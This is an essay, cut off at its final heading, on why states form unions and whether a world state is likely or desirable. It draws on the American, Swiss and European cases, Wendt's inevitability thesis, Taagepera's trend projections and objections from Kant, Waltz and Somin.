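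Parent (2011) argues in *Uniting States* that voluntary unions are "balancing coalitions of last resort", which states form against a danger when lesser forms of cooperation would fail. The threat has to be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". If it is mild, an alliance is enough, and if it is overwhelming, the states may surrender or run out of time to unite. If it will soon pass, they have no lasting reason to merge. If it falls mainly on one state, the others have little reason to give up their independence. These conditions seldom occur together, which may be why unions are so rare. The number of states has kept rising even though trade and communication have never been greater.

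Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, objects that Parent left out valid cases, including the 1958 merger of Egypt and Syria as the United Arab Republic. Domestic threats and politicians' personal interests helped bring about the merger. Syria's leaders feared local communists and each other, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was hugely popular among Arabs. Syria left after a coup in 1961, so the case shows that states can unite without the kind of threat Parent describes, but it gives no reason to expect such unions to last.

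Simulations in *Trilateral Politics in Hierarchy, War, and State Formation* give the theory some further support. Three artificial polities decide whether to merge and whether to attack each other. Mergers to hold off an attacker were 2.5 to 5 times as common as mergers for economic gain. The result depends partly on the model's assumption that defence is the only thing governments provide.

### The American bargain

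The thirteen American states fought Britain as a confederation. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not tax anyone. The states often ignored its requests. By the legal scholar Calvin Johnson's count, they paid 663 dollars of the 3.8 million that Congress requested in 1786. Amending the Articles required all thirteen states to agree, so Rhode Island alone blocked an import tax in 1782, and New York blocked another a few years later.

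The states had reasons to be afraid. Britain still held forts on American soil near the Great Lakes, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships. When indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in 1786, Congress could not pay for troops, and private donors financed the militia that defeated the rebels. Some supporters of a stronger union also feared war between the states. In the *Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton warned that separate states would fight over land, trade and debts, and end up with standing armies as Europe had. The historian David Hendrickson argues in *Peace Pact* (2003) that the Constitution was largely a settlement to prevent such wars.

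Delegates from twelve states met in Philadelphia in 1787. Virginia, the most populous state, wanted seats in Congress to depend on population. Delaware had about a thirteenth as many people, and one of its delegates warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally. The delegates compromised by giving each state two senators and dividing seats in the House of Representatives by population. To protect the bargain, the Constitution forbade taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A second compromise counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when dividing House seats, which gave slaveholding states extra power.

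The new government could also tax and punish citizens directly. Hamilton explained that a confederation must send an army against a state to force it to obey, whereas a federation can bring an individual before a court. This made enforcement practical for everyday use, and no international institution has had a similar power on the same scale.

Consent to the US Constitution was neither unanimous at first nor entirely free. The Constitution came into force once nine states had ratified it, which broke the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

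The union also failed to prevent a major war. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states, and Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won the presidency without carrying any slave state. Southern leaders concluded that they would be outvoted from then on and could lose slavery. Eleven states left, and about 700,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. Spolaore (2012) notes in *The Economics of Political Borders* that many people blame federalism for making the attempt to secede possible. The rebel states already had their own governments, taxes and militias, and the Constitution had no rule on whether a state could leave.

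### Switzerland's short war

After 1815 Switzerland was a confederation of 22 cantons with separate armies, tariffs and currencies. Liberals, strongest in the Protestant cantons, wanted a central government, but conservative Catholics feared it would interfere with their churches and schools. After armed liberals twice raided Lucerne, seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, in 1845. The confederation's assembly voted in 1847 to dissolve the league by force. General Guillaume-Henri Dufour defeated it in less than a month, and only about a hundred people died.

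The victors then wrote a constitution with two legislative chambers, based on the American model. The central government took over foreign policy and customs duties, and the cantons could no longer form separate alliances. They kept most of their control over their troops until a constitutional revision in 1874. By the usual count, which gives the smallest cantons half a vote, 15½ cantons accepted the constitution, and the 6½ that rejected it had to join anyway.

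Switzerland fits Riker's theory badly. Austria and other conservative powers sympathised with the Sonderbund and considered intervening, but they first had to deal with the revolutions that broke out across Europe early in 1848. The Swiss therefore united when their neighbours were unusually weak. A supporter of Riker could reply that everyone expected the neighbours to recover. The mild treatment of the losers and the extensive powers the cantons kept probably helped the union to last.

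### Why Europe pooled its coal but not its armies

Western European states began to unite by pooling control of heavy industry. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority so that war between the two countries would become "materially impossible". Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which started work in 1952. Its High Authority could tax producers directly, limit output in a crisis and fine firms that broke the rules. France had feared that a recovering Germany would use its steel to rearm, but under the new system neither country could rearm in secret. The Community thus addressed the commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one.

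The six governments next tried to unite their armies. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe. France was afraid of a new German army and proposed a European one instead. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952. It would have given their troops in Europe a common budget, uniform and command, and a companion plan provided for a European parliament and government to control them. Four parliaments ratified the treaty, but France's National Assembly rejected it on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264.

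Many French deputies did not want German soldiers in any uniform, and others refused to give up the French army. The danger had also eased after Stalin died and the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953. Above all, NATO was an easier solution. West Germany joined it in 1955 with a national army, and American troops protected everyone. The alliance made the military union unnecessary, much as Parent's theory predicts.

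Economic integration continued, and members now make trade policy together and share a single market. In most areas of law, 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population, can outvote the rest, and national courts enforce the result. Twenty-one of the 27 members use the euro. But foreign and defence policy still requires unanimity, and a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020. The Union therefore combines features of a federation and a confederation. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) cites Britain's part in the Iraq war as something the Union was powerless to stop.

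Rosato attributes the whole process of European integration to the Soviet threat, according to E-International Relations' *Integrating under Threat*. In his view, the fall of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed the reason for integration, which is why the European Union never became a military union. But its members created the euro and admitted most of eastern Europe after that threat had gone. The threat therefore seems to explain the lack of a military union better than it explains economic integration.

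### Europe rearms, country by country

Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection have recreated some of the conditions of 1950. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, but he soon withdrew the threat. *Europe's Choice* (Luli 2026) describes a European Union that has begun to build a political community on a shared sense of threat, after decades in which the single market inspired little loyalty.

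So far governments have pooled money and purchasing. In 2025 they relaxed the Union's budget rules for military spending and set up a jointly borrowed fund of 150 billion euros to lend to members that buy weapons together. In December they agreed to borrow another 90 billion euros for Ukraine, although Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic opted out of the cost. In January 2026 the Union's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, went further and suggested a standing European force of 100,000, asking whether the United States would be stronger with fifty state armies instead of one federal army.

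European governments still command their own troops. In March 2026 Macron offered European partners a role in French nuclear exercises, but he kept the decision to use the weapons for the French president alone. Parent's condition for union, that members share the threat equally, helps explain their caution. Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, spend heavily on defence. Spain, which is far from Russia, refused in 2025 to accept NATO's new target of spending 5% of national income on defence and related needs.

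### The campaign for a world federation

The atomic bombs of 1945 persuaded many people that the world had to unite at once. Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which compared the nation-state to a prison, became a bestseller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Truman carried some lines of Tennyson's about a "Federation of the world" in his wallet. In Gallup polls of 1946 and 1947, more than half of Americans favoured turning the United Nations into a world government that would control every country's armed forces, including their own.

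Several American groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had close to 50,000 members within two years. The organization wanted to give the United Nations limited powers, mainly over armaments, and leave everything else to the member states. Others wanted a complete world constitution, and a committee led by Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago published a draft in 1948. Clarence Streit led a rival campaign to begin with a federal union of democracies, which other countries could join once they had representative government.

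In 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution that would have made a world federation a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy. About twenty senators sponsored a similar one. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on these and rival proposals early in 1950, but Congress adopted neither resolution.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had made the most influential objection the year before in *The Illusion of World Government*. He argued that a constitution cannot create a community. People obey a government mostly out of habit and shared loyalty, and its police can deal with a few lawbreakers but cannot hold together a society whose members do not want to stay in it. The Americans of 1787 had a common language and had just won a war together, so their constitution strengthened a union that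 already existed. Niebuhr also wrote that many peoples had formed a community out of fear of a common foe, but none had done so out of fear of each other.

Hutchins and his colleagues believed that law and community grow together. The evidence partly supports each side. The Swiss built a durable federation across language and religious divisions within a year of fighting each other, and many Americans in 1787 felt more loyal to Virginia or Massachusetts than to the union. But both peoples had long experience of making decisions together, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union. Hamilton's warnings suggest that fear of one another helped unite the American states, contrary to Niebuhr's claim, although the states also had foreign enemies.

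The movement soon lost its political support. The Soviet government denounced world federation as a cover for American capitalism, tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, and backed North Korea's invasion the following year. In the United States, anti-communists accused federalists of disloyalty, and many of the state legislatures that had endorsed world government withdrew their resolutions. Around 1960 Niebuhr himself concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but he had no idea how to create one. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for achieving it by war against the Soviet Union.

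### Reviewing the Charter

Today's best-organised campaign has a more modest aim, a conference to review the United Nations Charter. Article 109 allows for one, with one vote for each member state. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can together call the conference, and no country can veto that decision. The founders included the article to reassure small states that resented the great powers' privileges, and they expected the conference within ten years. It has never taken place, as the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* notes.

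A coalition of civil society groups launched a campaign for a conference to review the UN Charter in September 2025, with the former Irish president Mary Robinson as its main speaker. Under the campaign's timetable, set out in Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, the General Assembly would vote for the conference in 2027 and the conference would start in 2030. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter* (2026), written by a supporter, Kazakhstan and The Gambia have endorsed the idea, and Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged a review conference. In September 2025, 148 countries called for UN reform of some kind, which commits them to much less.

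Any change to the UN Charter would still need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Club de Madrid's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crises* (2025) also warns that a conference might reduce the UN's powers. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, considers the prospect of amendment bleak but thinks a conference could still put public pressure on the five members. The campaign therefore offers a way to debate the veto, but this falls far short of forming a federation.

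### Why peace weakens the case for union

The world has no outside enemy to unite against. Ronald Reagan told the General Assembly in 1987 that countries would quickly forget their differences if aliens threatened them all. Diseases and climate change threaten everyone too, but each government can leave others to pay for fighting them.

Economists have also found that success in preventing war makes large states less attractive. A bigger country spreads the fixed costs of government, such as courts, embassies and armies, over more taxpayers. But its people, who must all live under the same laws, disagree more about what the government should do. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore 1997) builds a theory of borders on this trade-off. Spolaore's later paper has a simple version with three equally large regions, North, Centre and South.

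Suppose there are three regions, North, Centre and South, and separate government costs each person 12, of which 6 goes on defence against an outside enemy. A union of the three divides these fixed costs by three. It adopts the laws the Centre prefers, since the Centre's views lie in the middle, and people in the North and South lose 5 each from living under them. Then the enemy disappears and nobody needs an army.

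| Per person | Enemy present | Enemy gone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate government | 12 | 6 |
| Cost of government in a union | 4 | 2 |
| Saving from union | 8 | 4 |
| Gain from union in the Centre | 8 | 4 |
| Gain from union in the North and South | 3 | −1 |

While the enemy is present, all three regions vote for union. Once it has gone, the North and South vote to leave, although the union still benefits the three regions by 2 in total. The Centre could pay each of them 1.5 to stay, and all three would then gain. But Spolaore points out that the Centre could stop paying once the others had given up their chance to leave, so they may not believe the promise. Italy gave its German-speaking province of Bolzano a more credible promise in 1971, when it agreed with Austria that disputes over the province would go to the International Court of Justice. A world state could not make such an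 agreement, because there would be no other state to make it with.

A world state would also differ from the three regions because it would end the need for armies altogether. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, included this in a model where countries arm against each other and voters decide on borders. The number of countries comes out as the whole number closest to

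√((g − pe) / 2K)

Here g measures how much people dislike a distant government, K is the fixed cost of running one, p is the chance that a dealing between people from different countries turns into a conflict, and e is what each side has at stake. If g is 200 and K is 1, there are 10 countries when pe is 0 and 5 when it is 150. They all merge into one only when pe rises above about 195, so the expected stakes of conflict must almost equal people's dislike of distant rule. Nuclear weapons have raised e enormously, but they have also lowered p by making great powers more careful, so pe need not have risen.

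More trade has a similar effect, because a small country that can sell everywhere no longer needs a large home market. In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg found that the history of secession fits this pattern. Better enforcement of international law may also encourage countries to break up, since small states then need less protection. More than twenty new states appeared after the Cold War ended in 1990, though the collapse of communist rule was a separate cause. Measures that make it safer for states to live without a common government therefore tend to reduce the demand for one.

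### Unequal states, the handover of arms and differing values

States that would gain from a world government overall may still refuse it because of how it would divide power. A world parliament based on population would give India and China more than a third of the seats. If each state had one vote, countries with about 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. The American states compromised by creating one chamber of each kind, but Virginia had 13 times as many people as Delaware, whereas India has more than 100,000 times as many as Tuvalu. Rich countries would also expect poorer majorities to vote for large transfers. Spolaore notes that transfers based on income often make rich regions want to leave.

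Strong states would have to give up an advantage too. In the example used to illustrate Fearon's argument, where the disputed good is worth 1, the stronger state can expect 0.5 from war, so it can bargain for at least that much. A world court that judged its claim on the merits might award it 0.2. The state would then lose by accepting the court, unless the court also protected it from something worse, such as a nuclear war or a rival about to overtake it.

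A world union would also require states to hand over their arms. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) that every country cut its forces by a tenth a year while a United Nations force grew. Equal percentage cuts preserve the balance between rivals, but hidden weapons matter more as the cuts proceed. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each and one hides 5 more. Its advantage is 105 to 100 at first, 15 to 10 when both should be down to 10, and 5 to none at the end. By then the common force must be able to defeat the cheat, so states have to let it grow that strong before they know whether it will be impartial. The dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan of 1946 was largely about who would give up an advantage first. The American states hardly faced this problem, because Congress had fewer than a thousand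 soldiers in 1787 and the states kept their militias.

Differing values are a smaller obstacle if the common government does very little. The United World Federalists hoped to reduce this obstacle by limiting a world government to controlling weapons and leaving religion, schools and property to each country. Even such a government would have to decide who the aggressor is in a conflict over Kashmir, Taiwan or the Palestinian territories, and the answer depends on whose land it is.

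## Is a world state bound to come?

States that would have to give up their arms, their privileges or their claims to disputed land have good reasons to refuse a world government. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks those reasons can delay one but not prevent it. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) argues that anarchy itself will eventually push states into a union, because it makes war steadily more destructive and denies people and nations recognition, which Wendt thinks they want as much as safety. In the published version, he guessed that the union would take 100 to 200 years, with a question mark after the figure, but said his argument did not depend on the guess.

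### The struggle for recognition

Wendt takes the idea of recognition from the German philosopher Hegel. To recognise people is to accept them as independent persons with rights, whom nobody may harm without giving a reason. A slave lacks recognition, and so does an enemy in a lawless war. Wendt leaves out esteem, which people also want, because no state can guarantee it. Nations want recognition as much as individuals do, since a foreign army might kill people merely for their nationality.

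Masters and empires receive recognition without giving it. Wendt thinks such arrangements fail in the long run, partly because it takes a lot of resources to hold down people who want equal standing. He also agrees with Hegel that a master gets little satisfaction from being recognized by a slave he considers worthless. Wendt admits that unequal societies have lasted a very long time, sometimes with the consent of those at the bottom. He explains this by saying that people can have an interest in recognition without being aware of it. That explanation makes it hard to find evidence against the theory.

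Wendt thinks fear of war alone would not produce a world state. He accepts the political scientist Daniel Deudney's point that more destructive weapons favour larger states. Gunpowder helped kings defeat feudal lords, and nuclear missiles have made even a large state as vulnerable as an individual with no government. Wendt adds that anarchy encourages such weapons, because each state seeks a technological lead and its rivals then copy the technology. But states that can destroy each other may settle for deterrence, as the superpowers did. To unite, they would have to trust each other before any government existed to make trust safe. Wendt concludes that states will unite only when people see themselves as members of a larger group, and he expects the struggle for recognition to bring this about.

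### Five stages and an end-state

For Wendt, a group with a monopoly on organised violence is a state only if its subjects accept its rule as right, so a gang that ruled by force alone would not be one. A world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, use their national armies instead of its own, and have no single leader. Wendt thought a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would be a world state.

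He describes five stages on the way there:

1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anybody. A strong state may conquer a weak one, but the conquered will eventually revolt unless it treats them as equals. States of equal strength wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other.
2. In a society of states, governments respect each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Better weapons make these wars more costly, and citizens see less reason to die in them when their nation's survival is not at stake. They press their leaders to stop.
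3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help if a revolution somewhere produces an aggressive government. States still have a reason to defend peaceful neighbours, because otherwise they may soon have the aggressor on their own border.
4. Under collective security, all the states defend each other, but only for as long as they choose to. Any of them can leave and rearm.
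5. In a world state, a common authority enforces everyone's recognition, and no member can withdraw it.

Wendt does not claim that history follows this order exactly. He treats the Second World War as a temporary return to the first stage. If Germany and its allies had conquered the world, he argues, their subjects would either have broken away or won equal standing, which would have produced a world state by another route.

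A world state is the end-state of this process, a condition that a system tends to reach and then sustains. Wendt compares it to the growth of a kitten, which does not aim to become a cat but will become one unless it falls ill or dies. The future cat does not cause the kitten's growth, and a future world state does not cause anything today. The process continues because every arrangement short of a world state is unstable.

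Some systems cycle without ever settling, so the world might alternate between union and collapse. Wendt rejected this possibility, although he allowed that a world state could fall apart for a time. A theory that permits setbacks and sets no deadline is very hard to refute, however long the world stays divided.

### Could states have recognition without union?

Wendt calls the step from collective security to a world state the most difficult in his argument. States that respect and defend each other already seem to have the recognition they wanted, and Kant stopped at roughly this point. Wendt answers that a sovereign state keeps the right to decide that certain foreigners no longer deserve protection, and to kill them. He thinks recognition that depends on another state's goodwill is not really recognition. He also expects people to remember what anarchy was like, and thinks that governments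 proud of obeying the law would find it hard to justify leaving their promises non-binding.

This answer depends heavily on the premise that recognition is genuine only when someone enforces it. Even inside a state, people's rights depend on officials and soldiers continuing to honour them. Some neighbours also seem content without an enforcer. Norway left its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, and neither country has since wanted a common government to keep the other from invading.

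Wendt acknowledges that the great powers have the least to gain from joining a world state, but he expects them to join eventually because small states and armed groups will acquire more dangerous weapons, and because weaker states may merge into new great powers. He cited North Korea as one such threat, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The great powers responded with sanctions, summit meetings and deterrence, but none proposed forming a common government with it.

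### Does the theory leave room for choice?

Wendt helped found constructivism, a school of thought which holds that states' beliefs and habits shape world politics, and was well known for the phrase "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, therefore accused him of abandoning his own principles by calling a world state inevitable. Shannon argued that for a constructivist a world state is possible but never inevitable, because structures limit what people can do but people can also change them, and history can move backwards as well as forwards.

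In his reply to Shannon (2005), Wendt argued that thinking about an end-state makes people aware that their everyday actions help or hinder it. He said it also gives them hope and encourages them to believe that societies, like individuals, can decide their own fate. In the original article, he had argued that people still choose the route to the end-state, and that a united world could do things no separate state can.

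These are reasons to find the theory encouraging, but not evidence that it is true. People could choose how to reach a world state but not whether to reach one, which is less freedom than Shannon had in mind. Wendt's own comparison also allows for another ending, because some kittens die before they grow up. A large nuclear war might end the process in the same way.

### Nuclear danger as a reason to unite

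In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the historian Campbell Craig argues that nuclear weapons give states a reason to want a world state, but unlike Wendt he does not predict one. Deterrence has to work for as long as rival states have nuclear weapons, and a faulty warning system or a panicking leader could make it fail. The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, although Craig thinks neither side's basic security was at stake. He does not expect technology to remove the danger, because cheap decoys can defeat missile defences and no government could be sure that a first strike would destroy every enemy weapon.

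If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% every year, the chance of avoiding one is about 61% over a century but only 8% over five centuries. But if the yearly chance starts at 0.5% and gradually falls, halving every fifty years, perhaps because governments reduce their arsenals and improve their warning systems, the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 70%. So Craig's case for a world government is strongest if separate states cannot keep reducing the risk.

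States may also fail to act on a good reason. Craig himself describes how each government leaves the others to deal with problems that harm them all. Deudney, whose work he draws on, thinks states may keep tolerating anarchy even though it will sooner or later lead to nuclear war.

### Extending the trend

Other writers have tried to predict when a world state would form by extending historical trends. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used historical atlases to measure polities over 5,000 years. A simple count would give Tuvalu as much weight as Russia, so he calculated an effective number of polities, which gives large ones more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the polities' shares.

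Suppose four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land. The squares of these shares are 0.2025, 0.0841, 0.0441 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.3332, so the effective number of states is 1 divided by 0.3332, or 3.0. The smallest state hardly affects the result. Four equal states would give an effective number of 4, while one state with 70% and three with 10% each would give 1.9.

Taagepera found that the effective number by area fell from nearly a million to 24 by 1995, and the number by population fell from about a thousand to 15. The starting figures are rough estimates. The million, for example, is based on assuming that groups of about ten people each controlled some 100 square kilometres.

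The curve that best fits the area figures is 1300 × e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. On this curve, the effective number halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. The population curve falls more slowly and reaches 1 around 4300. Since a state with all the land would also have all the people, the two curves should reach 1 together, and with slight adjustments they do so around 4000. Taagepera thought a world state highly unlikely before about 2600, even if the number ran well below the trend. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, put the date at 3700 by area, 5000 by population and 4600 on a combined estimate, but warn that projections are not predictions.

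*One World Government by 2150*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends a different trend and gets a very different date. The size of the largest election ever held has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries, and the record is now 642 million voters, set in India in 2024. If the trend continued, an election would include everyone on Earth by about 2150. The post's author cheerfully calls the method nonsense. After perhaps one more doubling, no single country would have enough voters to set the next record, so the trend could continue only if countries voted together, which is what the forecast is supposed to show.

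More serious forecasts have also varied widely. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated a 50% chance of a world state by 2200, partly because he assumed that the Soviet Union would not shrink. Carneiro, who had argued that the first states arose through conquest among people who could not leave, extrapolated from his count of polities and projected that only one would remain by around 2300.

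Taagepera's data give two reasons to doubt that his trend will continue. First, the effective number of states by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100, and it was no lower after 1800. By 1995 it had risen to 15, although his curve gives about 6 for that year. Second, large empires often set new records for area by claiming nearly empty steppe, desert or tundra. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so a state larger than any before would have to conquer its neighbours or merge with them.

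### More states since 1945

The simple count of states has risen steeply since the Second World War, as the membership of the United Nations shows.

| Year | Members of the United Nations |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 |
| 1960 | 99 |
| 1980 | 154 |
| 1990 | 159 |
| 2000 | 189 |
| 2011 | 193 |

Some of the states that joined the United Nations after its founding were old, such as Japan, which joined in 1956, and Switzerland, which joined in 2002, but most were new. About a third of the world's people lived under colonial rule in 1939, and forty years later only a few small territories were still colonies. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia produced most of the growth in membership in the 1990s.

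Force only partly explains why colonial empires ended. In *Is global democracy possible?*, Koenig-Archibugi (2011) cites a study of 121 countries that became independent between 1816 and 1980, only 23 of which had fought their colonial rulers' armies. He argues that colonial rule ended largely because it lost legitimacy as ideas of self-determination and racial equality spread. Fear of wars like the one in Algeria may also have persuaded some governments to give up their colonies, though he reports that many historians doubt it was decisive.

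Because most of the new states are small, they changed the effective number of states less than they changed the simple count. Measured by area, the effective number was lowest in 1925, at 9, when the British Empire was at its largest. It rose to 19 by 1990 and to 24 after the Soviet Union broke up, slightly below the 29 that Taagepera's curve gives. He estimated that it would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada and Tibet regained its independence.

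Wendt counts the new states as support for his theory. Their people were struggling for recognition, and he thinks nations can join a stable larger union only after they have won it. But he also cites the fall in the number of polities, from perhaps 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200, as evidence that the world is heading for union. If rises and falls both support the theory, the number of states cannot be used to test it.

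### Is a democratic world state at least possible?

Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, asked a more modest question than Wendt, whether a global democracy is possible. In his 2011 article, he treated something that has never happened as possible unless it would lack a condition that research has found necessary. For each condition that sceptics think a global democracy would need, he looked for a democracy that had managed without it. One clear exception shows that a condition is not necessary, even if it usually helps.

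| Supposed condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A shared culture | In 166 countries, ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity had no significant effect on democracy |
| Wealth | From 1950 to 1990, countries became democracies at almost any level of income, though rich democracies lasted longer |
| Economic equality | Brazil and South Africa were democracies and almost as unequal as the world as a whole |
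| Small size | In over 200 countries between 1960 and 2000, larger ones did better on several measures of democracy |

Koenig-Archibugi uses India to answer the objection that a democracy might be able to lack one of these conditions but not several at once. India is a democracy with more than a billion people, and its 1991 census counted 114 languages. Between 1990 and 2003, about a third of its population lived on less than a dollar a day.

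One condition for democracy did survive Koenig-Archibugi's test, which is enough central power to protect rights and carry out decisions. The world does not have it. Realists say that states create such a power only through conquest or to resist an outside enemy. He replies that the end of the colonial empires and the growth of the European Parliament both had other causes. European governments gave the parliament more power largely because they worried that their union was not democratic enough.

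Neither example fully answers the realists. The end of empire broke up large polities, and the parliament gained its powers inside an existing union that has no army. India is also weaker evidence than it looks, because British rulers had brought most of it under one government, partly by conquest, before it became a democracy. It therefore does not show that such diverse peoples would unite by consent.

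Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, asks separately whether a democratic federal world state could last and whether people could bring it about. His statistical models suggest such a state would last about as long as the average democracy. To judge whether people could create one, he relies largely on opinion surveys and on how much authority states have already given to international organisations. Koenig-Archibugi (2025), in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*, highlights a survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, in which majorities in every country except the United States supported a democratic world government.

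Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, by a board member of the campaign group's Swedish branch, notes that support in such surveys is much lower when the question mentions giving up national independence. Koenig-Archibugi accepts that telling a pollster you like the idea is very different from campaigning or voting for it.

He does not estimate how likely a world state is. He rules out conquest, because nine states have nuclear weapons, and thinks a voluntary union would need favourable political conditions in countries across the world at the same time, which he calls unlikely. His evidence is a good reply to people who call a democratic world state impossible, but it is little help in judging whether one will ever exist, since a merger of Norway and Brazil would also be possible by the same test.

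## Would a world government turn into a tyranny?

Even if a democratic world state is possible, it might not stay democratic for long. The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that world government would be a nightmare of tyranny. Koenig-Archibugi notes that even philosophers who think people owe a great deal to foreigners, such as Martha Nussbaum and Jürgen Habermas, reject a single world state. A tyrant who ruled the whole world would have no neighbours to shelter his opponents or defeat his army.

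### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Immanuel Kant thought that reason called for a world republic, but in practice he recommended a voluntary league of states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is "a soulless despotism", which destroys "the seed of good" and finally breaks down into anarchy. He called a government despotic if it both made the laws and carried them out, because the rulers' private wishes then replace the public will. Under this definition, a king could avoid despotism even where a popular assembly did not.

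Scholars disagree about what Kant was objecting to when he warned that a world state would be despotic. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only the creation of a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), argues that Kant's objection also covers a world republic that states form voluntarily. Kant accepted that most states began in violence and thought they could reform, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic. Kant's 1795 wording gives Kleingeld some support, because it describes one power "overgrowing the rest". But his reason there is that laws weaken over distance, which would apply however the state was formed. In a 1793 essay he also blamed despotism on states having "grown too large". Fang's reading therefore seems better.

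Fang draws on Kant for two reasons why a world state would be harder to reform. Kant relied on free public debate to restrain rulers, and he thought people join in partly out of self-interest, when they can see how a law affects them. Global laws would be abstract and lawmakers would be far away, so debate might shrink to a few intellectuals whom a ruler could ignore. Better communications make it easier to govern at a distance, but they do not make people care about distant laws. Fang cites a 2020 review of research on local government that found people in larger municipalities participate less in politics.

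The second reason is that a world government would have no rivals. Kant believed that the danger of war moderates despotism, because a state needs wealth to be strong and cannot become rich without some freedom. There are as many historical examples against this as for it. Competition among China's Warring States, for example, favoured Qin, the most regimented of them. The political scientist Douglas Gibler has argued that countries afraid of losing territory centralise power, and that democracy tends to follow once their borders are settled. If he is right, ending the threat of war would remove one cause of despotism as well as one restraint on it.

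### Would states fight to control it?

Kenneth Waltz, the American founder of structural realism, expected the prospect of a world government to lead to civil war. He argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states will not entrust their safety to a central agency unless it is strong enough to protect them. The stronger the states are, and the more they fear each other, the stronger the agency has to be. But a stronger agency is also worth more to whoever runs it, and more dangerous if a rival does, so states that saw a world government coming would arm themselves to fight for control of it.

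A world government with few powers might not be worth a war to control, but limiting its powers helps only up to a point. Even a government limited to controlling weapons must be able to defeat its strongest member, and whoever commands that force could later take the powers the government was denied.

Federations show that a powerful central government need not provoke constant war. The United States has had one civil war in more than two centuries, and Switzerland has had none since 1848. Parties that lose an election usually accept the result because they expect to win a later one. The American system failed in 1860, when the South stopped expecting to win. A world government would be most at risk of civil war if a large country or religion also lost hope of winning elections.

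### Somin and the loss of exit

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, supports free trade and nearly open borders, and opposes world government for similar reasons. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that the most likely harm of a world government is a loss of variety among governments. Governments now compete for investment and skilled workers, and they can copy what works elsewhere. The example of the West also helped bring down communism in eastern Europe. A federal constitution might preserve some variety, but Somin observes that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises.

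Somin thinks losing the ability to leave would be worse. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to learn about policy, and they would understand even less about the government of the whole world. People choosing a country to live in have good reason to learn about its government, because they get the one they choose. Under a world government, people could not leave. Somin concedes that it might let them move more freely between its provinces, which could be a large gain, since only about 4% of people now live outside the country where they were born, partly because other governments keep them out. But for a refugee from persecution, a province under the same government is a poor substitute for a foreign country.

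Somin considers a lasting dictatorship the least likely and most serious danger. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, it would have about a 63% chance of becoming one within a century. (Somin's essay gives 37%, which is the chance that it would still be democratic.) The yearly risk might fall as people grew used to democracy, but Somin expects it to start higher, because much of the world's population has little or no experience of democratic government.

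### How totalitarian regimes have ended

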